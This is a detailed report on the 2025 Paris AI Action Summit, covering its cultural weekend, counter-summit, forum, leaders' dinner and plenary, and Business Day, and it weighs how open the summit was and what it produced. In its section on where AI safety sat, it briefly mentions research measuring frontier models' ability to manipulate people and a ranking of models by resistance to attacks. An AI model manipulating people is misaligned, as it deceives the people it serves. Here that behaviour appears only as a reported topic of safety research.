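CLEMI, a French public body for media education, organised the two o'clock debate at the BnF with the public broadcaster France Télévisions. Its subject was generative AI as "the great challenge" for news. François Saltiel, a radio journalist, moderated. The panellists were Étienne Klein, a physicist with a radio programme; Julien Pain, who presents a fact-checking programme on television; Françoise Soulié Fogelman, scientific adviser to the association Hub France IA; and the cartoonist Kak, president of Cartooning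 for Peace.

Klein argued that falsehood attracts people more than truth does, so France needed more media education and had to restore trust in experts. Kak said that a model he had tried produced an illustration in less than ten minutes but did much worse when he asked for a cartoon about current events. The French Ministry of Culture reported that the subject fascinated the audience, but it quoted only the panel. After the debate, two innovation managers from France Télévisions led a workshop on the same theme.

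Visitors could listen, try things out and talk to the RFI journalists on site. They could probably also put questions to the panel, since Graziella had invited readers to come and ask them, although the programme lists a discussion with the public only for the film evening. The organisers had already chosen the subject and the speakers, and they offered no draft text to comment on or proposals to vote on.

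Visitors had a more definite influence on future chatbots than on the summit. One workshop used Compar:IA, a tool the ministry had developed because most language models are trained mainly on English data. Users compare answers from different models and vote for the ones they prefer. The ministry planned to turn these votes into datasets to improve how later models handle French, while the debates offered visitors no comparable way to contribute.

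The theme of news came up twice more that week. On Monday the forum held a round table on AI, creation and information for invited guests. On Tuesday the OECD and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign manipulation online, held an event on the integrity of information, where Dati (2025), in *Discours de Madame Rachida Dati, ministre de la Culture*, called information a common good. She had announced both meetings in her opening speech at the BnF that weekend.

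### What went from the weekend to the summit

Dati promised in that speech to raise the concerns of creators "haut et fort", loud and clear, at the summit. She spoke on Saturday morning, before the public debates, so her promise can hardly have depended on what visitors thought. The French Ministry of Culture wrote afterwards that she had kept it. In its long account of the weekend, the ministry mentions no report, recommendations or other document for the summit.

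Like the science days, the weekend came too late to influence the leaders' declaration.

Other groups submitted their views to the summit in writing, outside the cultural weekend. On Friday 7 February, 38 European and international organisations called for respect for copyright, according to the Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Joint statement at the Paris 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025). A public consultation in the months before the summit had also collected several thousand contributions.

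The most concrete result of the weekend was Dati's announcement at the BnF of a national consultation, prepared beforehand, on a market for copyrighted works that would be fair to their creators. Chappaz launched the consultation with a speech on 2 June 2025 (Chappaz, 2025, *Discours de Clara Chappaz*). It brought together AI developers and rights holders, and the biggest technology companies attended the first meeting (Szczepanski, 2025, *Conciliation between AI and rights holders*).

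### The counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde

On the afternoon of Monday 10 February, some of the people who felt left out held their own meeting in a theatre about 400 metres from the Grand Palais. Éric Sadin, a philosopher who writes about digital technology, conceived this "counter-summit" and organised it with the Syndicat national des journalistes (SNJ), a journalists' union. He worked particularly with Éric Barbier, a newspaper reporter who handles generative AI for the union. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'I.A* (2025) announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, journalists, translators, dubbing actors and animators.

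Sadin made his case beforehand in an article for the Australian paper Green Left. He expected the summit to be a publicly funded "gigantic propaganda fest" where entrepreneurs and engineers would judge their own work. He proposed instead that people from many professions first testify about how AI had already affected their work, including translators whose publishers now paid them less to correct machine translations. Each profession would then draft a charter of minimum demands without waiting for legislators, whom Sadin thought too dazzled by innovation to help much.

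Nineteen organisations of authors and artists, four of them for translators, backed the counter-summit in a joint statement, Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025). They objected to the plundering of works, insecure employment and cultural impoverishment, and said it would "finally" let representatives of civil society speak.

The event did take place. In *Sommet IA*, an article in an art newspaper, Pillaudin (2025) counted about thirty speakers. The article dates the event to both 10 and 11 February, but its photo caption and the organisers' announcements give only Monday 10 February. The actor Vincent Elbaz said that scripts partly written by ChatGPT were circulating, and admitted that he acted in films that used AI for some scenes.

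Most of the speakers in VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) came from outside the arts. Sandrine Larizza, a trade unionist at the French employment service, said generative AI now answered unemployed people's emails instead of staff and sent them a mass of poor job offers. Marie Vairon, from a postal workers' union, described a bot that handled about 300,000 calls a month at the post office's bank. Stéphanie de Vanssay, from a teachers' union, was less hostile. She said pupils were using AI "whether we like it or not", so schools urgently had to explain how and why to use it.

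This complaint contrasts with the official claims of openness. Dati had called her weekend "widely open to the public", which was true of entry, and Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, wrote in the press kit that the summit was "unprecedented in its inclusiveness".

The ministry also let angry critics speak. At the opening round table in the BnF, Cécile Rap-Veber, head of the music rights society Sacem, accused AI companies of "pillage", the same word the nineteen organisations used two days later. But she and the other rights societies wanted better payment. Sadin thought this demand was a mistake, because anyone who asks for payment has already accepted that machines will do the creating. The BnF gave much more of a platform to people who wanted to negotiate the terms of AI in culture than to those who opposed its spread.

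The list of speakers also supports the critics. The BnF programme lists nobody as a translator or trade unionist. A creative director from Google DeepMind was on the film panel, Meta supported one of the installations, and Microsoft had helped to make a digital model of St Peter's Basilica that was on show. Sadin was less fair when he said the summit ignored education entirely. CLEMI had organised a debate and a workshop on education, though only for one afternoon and not at the Grand Palais.

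The SNJ-CGT (2025), a different journalists' union from the one behind the counter-summit, disputed the claim of openness for the summit itself. On 6 February it protested that the organisers had refused entry to recognised specialist reporters, some of whom had long worked on the summit. It demanded that the press be able to follow the event and that accreditation be transparent.

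## The forum at the Grand Palais, 10 February

The summit proper began on Monday 10 February at the Grand Palais. Both days there were by invitation only, according to the OECD's calendar of the week's events.

In its press kit, the Élysée announced almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society. It had invited these people "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit" and because they wanted to contribute to the debate. The Élysée didn't explain there who judged commitment or how the organisers divided the places between companies and NGOs. Taken literally, the wording favours people who already agreed with the summit's aims, though several fierce critics got in. Bletchley's rule that the corporate places should go to firms building the most powerful models was much narrower, but an outsider could at least check whether a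 guest met it.

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, wanted some of the places to serve a more commercial purpose. She told Maddyness that "selected French companies" would be able to meet top researchers, heads of state and other decision-makers that Monday. She confirmed Mistral AI, Pigment and Alan.

AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency, counted "almost 1000 attendees" from business, government and civil society on the first day. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation whose director, Maricarmen Sequera, took part, reported more than 1,000 in *AI Action Summit*. The Élysée's figure was a forecast that excluded government delegations, so the total would have been well above 1,000 if everyone had come. Even by the lowest figure, the forum was six or seven times the size of the Bletchley summit.

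Outsiders learned the forum's format late. On 31 January, Imane Bello, who followed the summits for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, still expected "thematic round tables reserved for leaders" (Bello, 2025, *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*). That would have been closer to the Bletchley summit. The forum held ten days later was a large conference with an exhibition attached.

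### The main stage and the smaller rooms

Steph Wright, head of the Scottish AI Alliance, gives the fullest account of the day (Wright, in *The Paris AI Action Summit*). She arrived at about 8:15 and walked into a hall of exhibits from around the world, with artworks projected onto a central area.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, opened the summit. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes her as saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of applying AI. The keynote speaker was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train image recognition. Her talk was a general history of AI, which baffled Wright, who assumed this audience already knew it.

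The programme then split across several spaces. *AI Summit For Action Day 1*, by O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, reports seven panels on the main stage and gives the titles of six. Wright's account and the government's programme cover some of the other spaces.

| Space | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Main stage | Future of work; AI, creation and information; privacy, security and democracy; inclusive governance; competitive and sustainable AI "ecosystems"; open AI in the public interest |
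| Auditorium | Building trustworthy AI |
| Workshops | Children's development; gender equality and human rights |
| Short pitches | Sign language; attacks on generative AI; education; brain cancer; "composite learning" |
| Stands | Farming, climate, disaster relief, media, heritage, new materials and others |

The main-stage panels were more critical of the industry than the rest of the day would suggest. In the first, on work, Gilbert Houngbo of the International Labour Organization argued that people had less to fear from AI than from being unprepared for the jobs that would use it (French Tech Journal's *AI Summit Day 1*). Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, which represents more than 20 million workers, wanted workers to have a say in how AI develops (*UNI GS to AI Action Summit*, 2025). Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher, from the Vatican, warned that AI accelerates inequality and said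 nobody should measure human worth by economic performance. He got a big round of applause, and Wright, who isn't religious, went to find him afterwards to thank him.

The next panel dealt with copyright. Jane Ginsburg, a law professor at Columbia University, defended licensing as the virtuous way to train models on creative work. Other speakers discussed schemes that let artists opt out of having their work used, and someone pointed out that artists can't opt out if they don't know a company has their data. The film director Nabil Ayouch adapted Donald Trump's slogan about oil drilling to "regulate baby, regulate".

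Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, said there was a "desperate need" for more international co-operation and that countries were still a long way from a joint approach. He was speaking in a discussion of privacy and democracy covered by The Irish Times' *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy* (2025). On the public-interest panel, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin said the big technology companies had gone back on almost every voluntary commitment they had made about responsible AI.

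The workshops Wright attended were a rapid series of speakers with no audience interaction. The session on children had about 15 speakers, including representatives of OpenAI and Google. They left straight after speaking, before she could hand them a leaflet with demands that children had drawn up in London the week before.

Another set of talks ran in the afternoon for viewers outside the building. Project Syndicate, an international publisher of opinion articles, announced a live broadcast from inside the summit in its programme, *AI Action Summit*. Viewers could register to watch, and the international press could ask questions in two of the panels. One panel paired Sasha Luccioni, a researcher on AI's climate impact, with the head of the oil company TotalEnergies to discuss how AI could become a net benefit for the planet.

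### Stands, pitches and private meetings

The exhibition took up much of the day and the building. The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings together governments, companies and NGOs, contributed 50 "AI for good" projects (Paris Peace Forum, *The Summit*). Others came from the "AI Convergence" challenges, a state-backed competition. More than 100 applicants met the four-working-day deadline, and a jury drawn from several ministries picked 35 (French government, *France 2030*, 2025). The winners then had about two months to produce something to show.

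The French government's *France 2030 & IA* (2025) listed presentations to the minute. At 10:59 one team was to present real-time translation between sign language and speech, at 11:10 another was to present a ranking of models by how well they withstand attacks, and at 11:21 there was to be a presentation on education. Four other projects shared a stand in shifts. CivicDataLab, from India, had two hours there to show a tool that helps officials plan for floods.

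The Élysée also expected the forum to allow "many bilateral meetings" between people who had never gathered in this format. These meetings may have been the most useful part of the day for many guests, but there is no public list of who met whom. The deals between companies are better documented. Macron told the hall that Peugeot and Citroën had finalised an agreement with Mistral that day, and Mistral also announced a defence partnership with the German company Helsing.

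Some of the most senior guests had engagements elsewhere. The schedule that the European Commission (2025) published for its president, Ursula von der Leyen, listed only two events for Monday, a meeting of European leaders and chief executives at the Élysée and then Macron's dinner. Her vice-president Henna Virkkunen was due to speak at the day's sessions instead.

Companies had the last slot before the president. Maddyness (2025) announced demonstrations by Sundar Pichai of Google, John Elkann of the carmaker Stellantis, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Patrick Pérez of the Paris laboratory Kyutai, which had just released a model for simultaneous translation. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Pichai as saying that day that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

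### Where AI safety sat

None of the six main-stage panels with known titles was about the dangers of frontier models. The session closest to that topic was the one on trustworthy AI in the Auditorium, where Bengio and Amodei probably spoke. Wright had registered for it but got lost on the way and found it full.

The exhibits also covered safety. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had the shared stand from 8:30 to 10:00 to present its work measuring how well frontier models can manipulate people. The slot was unlucky because guests were still arriving when it began, and it then overlapped with the start of the programme. Later in the morning, a few minutes were given to the start-up PRISM Eval's ranking of models by their resistance to attacks. The European AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the EU's AI law, planned a panel with an update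 on the law's codes of practice.

Many people who work on safety found this insulting. The AI newsletter Transformer complained in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that the safety report had been "quite literally pushed into a back room" while executives took centre stage. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* described the room as one of many side events. RUSI, a British defence think tank, was the most critical. Its *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* said discussion of risk had been "excised" rather than deprioritised, and described companies presenting their safety policies at hastily organised events in hotels around Paris.

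The day included a full session on trustworthy AI inside the Grand Palais, so "excised" is too strong. Another RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, makes a better complaint. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the programme included no follow-up with them. The Élysée's press kit had presented the summit as a chance to "take stock" of such commitments. Wildeford credited Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI with new commitments in the run-up to the summit, so there was material to discuss. A session in which these companies explained their frameworks and took questions would have fitted easily into a day with seven main-stage panels.

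The organisers seem to have made this choice deliberately. RUSI reported banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction", a slogan close to Bouverot's opening line. Transformer took her to be dismissing existential risk. She may have meant something else, since she had used nearly the same phrase in the press kit about making AI less mysterious to the public, and had promised VOA's readers a summit that was "neither catastrophizing, nor naive". Still, a researcher who had come to talk about loss of control would have had little doubt that "science fiction" referred to their concerns.

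### Macron's closing speech

Macron spoke at the end of the afternoon. The government published his full speech as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025). The text is the best evidence of what the hosts wanted from the forum.

He began in French, speaking of AI in the service of humanity and promising to keep defending copyright and protecting children. Then he switched to English and called the summit "the collective 'Choose for AI'". The phrase echoes Choose France, the annual meeting at which Macron courts foreign investors. Before the summit, Bouverot had described it to Maddyness as a mix of Choose France, the Paris technology fair VivaTech and a diplomatic meeting.

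The main news was €109 billion of private investment in France over the coming years. Macron had already revealed the figure on Sunday evening, and at the forum he presented it to the investors and thanked them. The total included €30 to 50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a giant data centre and €20 billion from the Canadian fund Brookfield. Macron argued that, relative to the size of the French market, the investment matched the big recent announcements in the United States.

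Macron spent most of the rest of his speech arguing for building in France. He said the country would train 100,000 AI specialists a year instead of 40,000 and had identified 35 sites for data centres. It had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before, and more than three quarters of its power was nuclear, so investors could "plug, baby, plug" rather than "drill, baby, drill". He said permits would come quickly, following the approach used to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral after the fire, with one person in charge and a fixed deadline. He also wanted simpler rules in Europe.

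In this part of the speech, Macron spent one sentence on regulation and the public interest, saying he would return to them with the heads of state and government the next day. He then told the audience that they had to choose Europe and France for AI, and that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

Macron closed the day by talking about investment, a natural subject in front of so many investors, although the panels had covered much more. His division of the work is still significant, because the unions, NGOs and artists had spent the day discussing regulation and the public interest, and he left those subjects to a meeting that most of them would probably not attend. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* also concluded that he clearly used the summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI.

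Afterwards Macron watched an AI artwork by Agoria, and Euronews (2025) reported that a DJ closed the day. (Agoria is himself a DJ, so this may have been a single act.)

### What the guests made of it

Wright left tired and mostly glad. She had met Stuart Russell, found possible partners for her work on children and AI, and heard people talk about "the right things". She also felt a "palpable tension" between those who wanted growth and those who wanted fairness and protection from present harms. She heard little about the environment, though she had missed many sessions.

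Sequera was torn as well. TEDIC reported that she thought it one of the most relevant events she had attended, because of the size of the agenda and the number of high-level leaders. But TEDIC also called the panels on human rights few, shallow and dominated by big technology companies, and said Latin America was largely absent. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group that TEDIC quoted, noted that most representatives came from Europe and North America. The Paris Peace Forum says it amplified voices from the Global South through its projects. Both can be true, because a project could have a stand without having a speaker on the main stage.

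The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, judged the forum from its agenda before it opened. It counted notably more speakers from industry than from civil society, and no panel in the main programme on discrimination or sustainability. The EFF was right about discrimination, as gender equality was covered in a workshop instead, but wrong about sustainability. The main stage had a panel on "sustainable" AI ecosystems, at which one speaker insisted that sustainability and performance go together. Müller (2025), in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thought the summit had put AI's own sustainability on the international agenda permanently, despite the "Big Tech party beats".

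Euronews compared the summit to a technology fair or even a festival. *AI Summit*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, criticised an "uncritical embrace" of AI and a flurry of investment announcements. Axios also reported a consistent message at the Grand Palais that the opportunities of AI now far outweighed the threats. That matches what Pichai and Macron said, but it leaves out Gallagher, Ayouch and Birhane, who spoke on the same stage earlier in the day. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found general agreement that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, with no guarantee that the alternatives would win.

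None of the known sessions had a mandate to agree on anything. New regulation was not on the agenda, as Table.Media's *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) noted that morning, and the Élysée had promised only talks, round tables and presentations, largely about problems AI could solve. Birhane told a full hall that companies break their promises, but no company had to answer her and nobody was recording amendments. The forum let people learn what others thought, show projects and meet each other, and by Wright's account it did this well. Governments had agreed beforehand on anything they endorsed there. For example, the gender workshop launched a call that 12 governments, including France, Canada and the United Kingdom, already backed.

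## The Élysée dinner and the leaders' plenary, 10 and 11 February

Macron ended the forum by promising to take up regulation and the public interest with the heads of state and government. He could do so at a dinner at the Élysée that evening, Monday 10 February, and at the leaders' plenary at the Grand Palais the next morning. The dinner was private, though at least one journalist was among the guests. At the plenary, the leaders spoke in front of the press.

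### Dinner at the Élysée

The Élysée's press kit had announced a dinner for Macron's counterparts and "a few leading figures" in AI. The guest list seems to have been broader. *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (Embassy of India, Paris, 2025) lists heads of state and government, leaders of international organisations, chief executives of major AI companies and "other distinguished participants". It names none of the executives, so it is unclear whether they came from the firms that had met Sunak at Bletchley. The guests included Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and co-chair of the summit; JD Vance, the US vice president; António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; and Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice premier who had come as President Xi Jinping's special representative.

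Accounts of the Élysée dinner differ, and it is unclear what kind of evening Macron intended. NDTV's *PM Modi, French President Emmanuel Macron attend welcome dinner in Paris* (2025) describes it as a welcome. The UN called it a working dinner, as did the European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné* (2025). *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 10, 2025* (Sanger, 2025) says the American delegation called it an "informal working dinner". (David Sanger of The New York Times was writing for the press pool, a small group of journalists who cover the vice president on behalf of the rest.) Macron greeted his guests on X with "Let's get to work!", but the Commission expected only "further opportunities for dialogue". Neither the Commission, the UN nor the Indian embassy mentioned an agenda, a draft text or a decision.

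Vance arrived at 8:26 pm and went inside without the press pool. The little that the public knows about the dinner conversation concerns his departure. Worldcrunch, an international news site, reported that he left the room just before Zhang took the floor. But Dominique Seux, the only French journalist at the dinner, recalled that Vance left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN", and that he clearly took the speech as "pure anti-Trumpism".

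The two versions differ on whether Vance refused to hear the Chinese speaker at all or objected to what he heard. Seux was in the room, which favours his version, but his account comes third-hand, through The Telegraph and then Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*. In both versions guests gave speeches, so the dinner was at least partly formal.

*China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, probably also reports Zhang's remarks at the dinner. It says he spoke "at the AI Action Summit" on Monday, the day before the plenary, and the newsletter International Intrigue had said he was not scheduled to give any grand remarks. According to Xinhua, he called on other countries to develop AI for good, deepen their co-operation on innovation, share the benefits more widely and improve global governance.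 He also invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. The article doesn't mention trade or the UN, so either Xinhua left those passages out or Zhang spoke twice that day.

International Intrigue also wrote that in Paris that week, leaders short of money wanted technology companies to invest in their countries, and the companies wanted a more sympathetic hearing on regulation in return. A private dinner with both groups would have suited such conversations, though nobody has reported one from this dinner.

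### The running order on Tuesday morning

*World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* (2025), an AFP preview in Hürriyet Daily News, gives the planned times for the plenary. Most of the actual times come from Sanger's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025* (2025), because the pool had to note where Vance was.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 8:45 | Planned arrival of political leaders and executives |
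| Shortly before 10:00 | Vance enters; the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and Clara Chappaz greet him |
| 10:00 | Planned start of the plenary |
| Until 10:50 | Brief talk by Macron, much longer opening address by Modi |
| 10:50 | Vance takes the stage |
| By 11:16 | Vance has finished |
| Next | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission |
| During the morning, place in the order unclear | António Guterres |
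| End | Concluding address by Modi, closing speech by Macron, group photograph |
| 13:08 | Vance reaches the Élysée, where Macron greets him for lunch |

If Macron had closed the plenary before he received Vance at the palace, the session lasted about three hours at most. The two hosts used up to 50 minutes before anyone else spoke. After Vance's speech, about two hours remained. Xinhua counted leaders and senior representatives from more than 30 countries in the group photograph. If each of them had spoken in those two hours, they would have had about four minutes apiece, with no time left for international organisations or companies. An equal split of Seoul's online session, which was also short, would have given each party twice as long.

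Macron walked in with Modi at his side and greeted von der Leyen and other leaders, and Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, reached over to shake his hand. The Currency's *The Trump effect* describes Macron's greeting of Vance as the moment everyone was waiting for. Vance, who was on his first trip to Europe since taking office, told Macron, "It's good to be here."

The Élysée had promised that high-level guests from companies, civil society and international organisations would join the leaders, and Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described Vance's audience as global leaders and technology executives. Elon Musk, whom Macron had invited personally, did not join the crowd at the Grand Palais, according to *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025). The musician Pharrell Williams spoke on a panel there on Tuesday, according to a caption in News4JAX's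 *JD Vance is delivering a keynote speech at Paris AI summit* (2025), but it is unclear whether the panel was part of the plenary or came before or after it.

The press could follow at least the main speeches directly. Sanger noted that Vance's was "open press", meaning any accredited journalist could cover it, and the French foreign ministry's website had a "Watch the Summit" section. India published both of Modi's addresses in full. Readers can therefore learn what these leaders said in the hall without relying on a chair's summary, as they had to for Bletchley.

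Macron posed for the group photograph with leaders and other guests at the end of the plenary, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Zhang was in the photograph, but Vance presumably was not, since several reporters said he left soon after his speech. At Bletchley, by contrast, the Americans were in the inner group on the second day, and China was missing from the official picture.

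### Modi, Vance and von der Leyen

As co-chair, Modi gave two speeches, one near the start and one near the end. In the first, he called for a collective effort to set standards that address risks and build trust, but said that governance also meant making sure everyone had access to AI, especially in the Global South. He offered to share India's experience of building public digital services on open technology for 1.4 billion people. He said India was also developing its own large language model because of the country's diversity. He announced that India would host the next summit.

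Sanger told his fellow reporters that the speech was worth their time. It was also the clearest benefit of the Paris guest list. India had signed the Bletchley declaration but was not one of the eleven governments that backed the safety-testing statement from Sunak's small group. Fifteen months later, at the Paris opening, its prime minister spoke in front of the American vice president, and for longer than the French host.

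Vance then said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

Much of this was aimed at people in the audience. CSIS highlighted his attacks on two European laws. He said the Digital Services Act forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation", and that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, made it too complicated for small firms to sell in Europe. He added that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not" accept that. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes,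 without naming China.

He did promise to keep large and small developers on a level playing field and to put American workers at the centre of AI policy. He also wanted international rules, provided that they fostered the technology instead of strangling it. Chloe Autio, an AI policy consultant who was at the summit, found the speech "a lot more balanced than what some people were expecting". That is a fair description of its content, but for the other governments the speech was still mostly a list of what the United States would refuse, and they had no opportunity in the session to ask what it might accept.

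Von der Leyen spoke directly after him. She said the AI race was far from over and its leadership was still "up for grabs". Her main announcement was InvestAI, a Commission plan to add €50 billion to the €150 billion that more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged, for a total of €200 billion. She also presented plans for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models, and for a European AI research organisation like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

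This use of the plenary was close to what Macron had done at the forum the evening before. A large pledge that companies had made elsewhere became news because a leader presented it in front of the world's press. The other leaders did not need to agree to it or even discuss it.

Guterres told the leaders that most developing nations "find themselves left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February*. He proposed that countries use the UN to bring their national rules closer together, through a global dialogue on AI that UN members had already agreed to establish.

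### Did anyone answer anyone else?

The leaders who spoke after Vance barely responded to his criticism. Von der Leyen had the best opportunity, as the next speaker and the head of the institution he had just criticised. *AI summit in Paris*, from the German technology news site heise online, notes that she did not address his criticism and concentrated on investment. She did say that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", which Brussels Signal's *US VP Vance slams EU censorship at Paris AI summit* (2025) took as praise for regulation. National Herald's *Paris AI summit* adds that she acknowledged concerns about the EU's rules. Her remark about safety contradicts Vance's speech, but she could easily have written it before she heard him.

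CSIS and Brussels Signal both say that Vance left before von der Leyen spoke. Pieter Haeck, a reporter cited in *The new AI world order emerges in Paris*, says Vance left soon after his own speech, without waiting for all the leaders who followed. CSIS thought the snub symbolised the distance between the EU and the United States, but also found it odd, because von der Leyen had chosen to talk about action and optimism too. Vance might have agreed with parts of her speech if he had stayed.

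Macron came closest to a reply when he stressed the need for "rules" and a "framework of trust" for AI. The Brussels Times presented this as his response to Vance and to the absence of the United States and Britain from the declaration. The response was mild, and Vance was not in the hall to hear it if the reports of his early departure are right.

On Wednesday, a day after the plenary, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question in Beijing about Vance's remarks on authoritarian regimes. He said that China took the safety and security of AI seriously and opposed drawing lines along ideological differences, as reported in Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences, says FM on Vance’s remarks* (2025). Over the previous two days, Vance had left the room around the time Zhang spoke, and Zhang apparently had not spoken at the plenary where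 Vance did. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who headed the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, and sat on the summit's steering committee, found it "stunning" that talk of safe and reliable AI had been left to the Chinese.

### Lunch and the afternoon meetings

Nothing suggests that the leaders held a closed working session together after the photograph. Vance's lunch at the Élysée was only for him, Macron and their wives. Sanger thought it looked like a social occasion, while the White House's *Vice President JD Vance Meets with President Macron of France* (2025) describes a productive discussion of trade, the war in Ukraine and co-operation on AI models. Both accounts may be accurate. Guterres' published programme lists a breakfast with Barrot before the plenary and a meeting with the head of the Council of Europe, but no further session with the other leaders.

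At about 3:15 pm, Vance received von der Leyen and Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, at the American ambassador's residence. With the press still in the room, von der Leyen praised the optimism of his speech and said nothing about their differences on strategy. Vance then told the reporters they had to leave so that the "real conversation" could begin.

He had said the subjects would be trade, economic and security matters. The guest list fits this, since von der Leyen brought her trade adviser and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was not on it. At 4:27 pm, the press pool found Vance and Modi discussing Monday's dinner. "It was a very good get together," Modi said, and Vance agreed that it was very nice.

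Before the trip, Vance told Breitbart News that his main reason for going was to talk privately with other leaders, above all about ending the war in Ukraine, according to Value the Markets' *VP Vance on 1st foreign trip joins world leaders in Paris*. The summit was useful to him because so many leaders were in one city. The French format suited these conversations well, though they were not necessarily about AI.

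### The plenary and Sunak's small group

The nearest equivalent at Bletchley was the small group that Sunak convened on the second day.

| | Sunak's group, 2 November 2023 | Élysée dinner, 10 February 2025 | Leaders' plenary, 11 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 11 behind the testing statement, counting the EU; no China | Several, including the United States, China and India | More than 30 countries in the group photograph, including China |
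| Companies | Leading AI developers, as parties to the testing statement | Chief executives of major AI companies, as guests | Executives, as guests |
| Press | Outside the room | Pool outside, at least one journalist at the table | Main speeches open to the press |
| Output | Statement on testing models before and after release | No known text or decision | Speeches, investment plans and a declaration that officials had drafted beforehand |

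The companies' position changed most between Bletchley and Paris. At Bletchley they had joined governments in a statement about their own models. In Paris their executives could listen to Vance and von der Leyen, but they were not asked to accept anything at the plenary.

In return, the plenary put positions on the record, so anyone can check what Vance told the Europeans about their laws and hold his government to its promise about small developers. A public session also gives a hearing to countries that a small group would leave out. There is good evidence that this happened for India in Paris, but less for small states. Guterres spoke on behalf of poorer countries, but the press wrote mostly about the large powers, and a four-minute speech by the leader of a small country would have had to compete with Vance for attention.

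The plenary was a poor place to bargain, because a leader who has said on camera that his country "cannot and will not" accept something can hardly concede it an hour later. The other leaders had also prepared speeches. Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, was due to tell his counterparts that AI needed "clear rules", according to a draft AFP saw before he arrived.

Leaders sometimes negotiate at summits. Worldcrunch explains that officials usually leave them a few bracketed passages on which the negotiators could not agree. To settle these, leaders need a session where they can discuss wording with each other, and Tuesday's known programme had none. The media reported before the plenary began that the United States and Britain would not sign the declaration as it stood, and both countries still held that position after three hours of speeches.

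## The Business Day and the side events, 11 February

While the leaders gave their speeches at the Grand Palais on Tuesday morning, thousands of other people were attending AI events elsewhere in Paris. The French foreign ministry counted more than 100 side events, including Business Day.

### Business Day at Station F

Business Day was part of the official summit programme, but the French government left most of the organising to Bpifrance, the public investment bank; France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors; Numeum, a trade body for digital companies; and Station F, a start-up campus. The economy ministry's directorate for business supported them, mainly through its start-up team, according to La French Tech's press release *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle*. The programme had four strands: stands and talks on promising uses of AI, debates about its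 effects on particular sectors, discussions among public and private financiers, and meetings meant to lead to contracts and investment in start-ups.

The timetable in La French Tech's *Are you ready for Business Day?* began at 9:00 with the winners of "AI for Efficiency", a state competition for useful applications that drew more than 500 entries. Six round tables on industry, climate, cyber security, finance, health and the workplace ran one after another in the same room from 11:05 to 17:00. Start-ups usually shared the stage with large companies. The finance panel, for example, had Qonto and Pigment alongside Crédit Agricole and Morgan Stanley. According to Numeum (2025), its president, Véronique Torner, was to speak on another stage with Patrick Martin, head of the employers' federation MEDEF.

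Entry was by invitation only. France Digitale gave its members a code for tickets and told everyone else to ask whichever organisation had invited them (France Digitale's *Business Day*). Roxanne Varza, the director of Station F, warned readers four days beforehand that a pass for the Grand Palais would not be enough (Varza (2025), in *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F*).

France Digitale had expected more than 2,000 people. About 4,000 came, according to Walt (2025), in *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*, which calls Business Day the biggest event of the week. (The cultural weekend had more visitors, though over two days.)

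Macron and Clara Chappaz both spoke at Station F. Rose (2025), in *French tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit*, describes French executives crowding the main hallway, hoping to speak with the president. He told them that if Europe left the field to American and Chinese champions, it might have the best rules in the world but nothing to regulate. He had put off the subject of regulation at the forum, but at Station F he raised it himself as a reason to build companies first.

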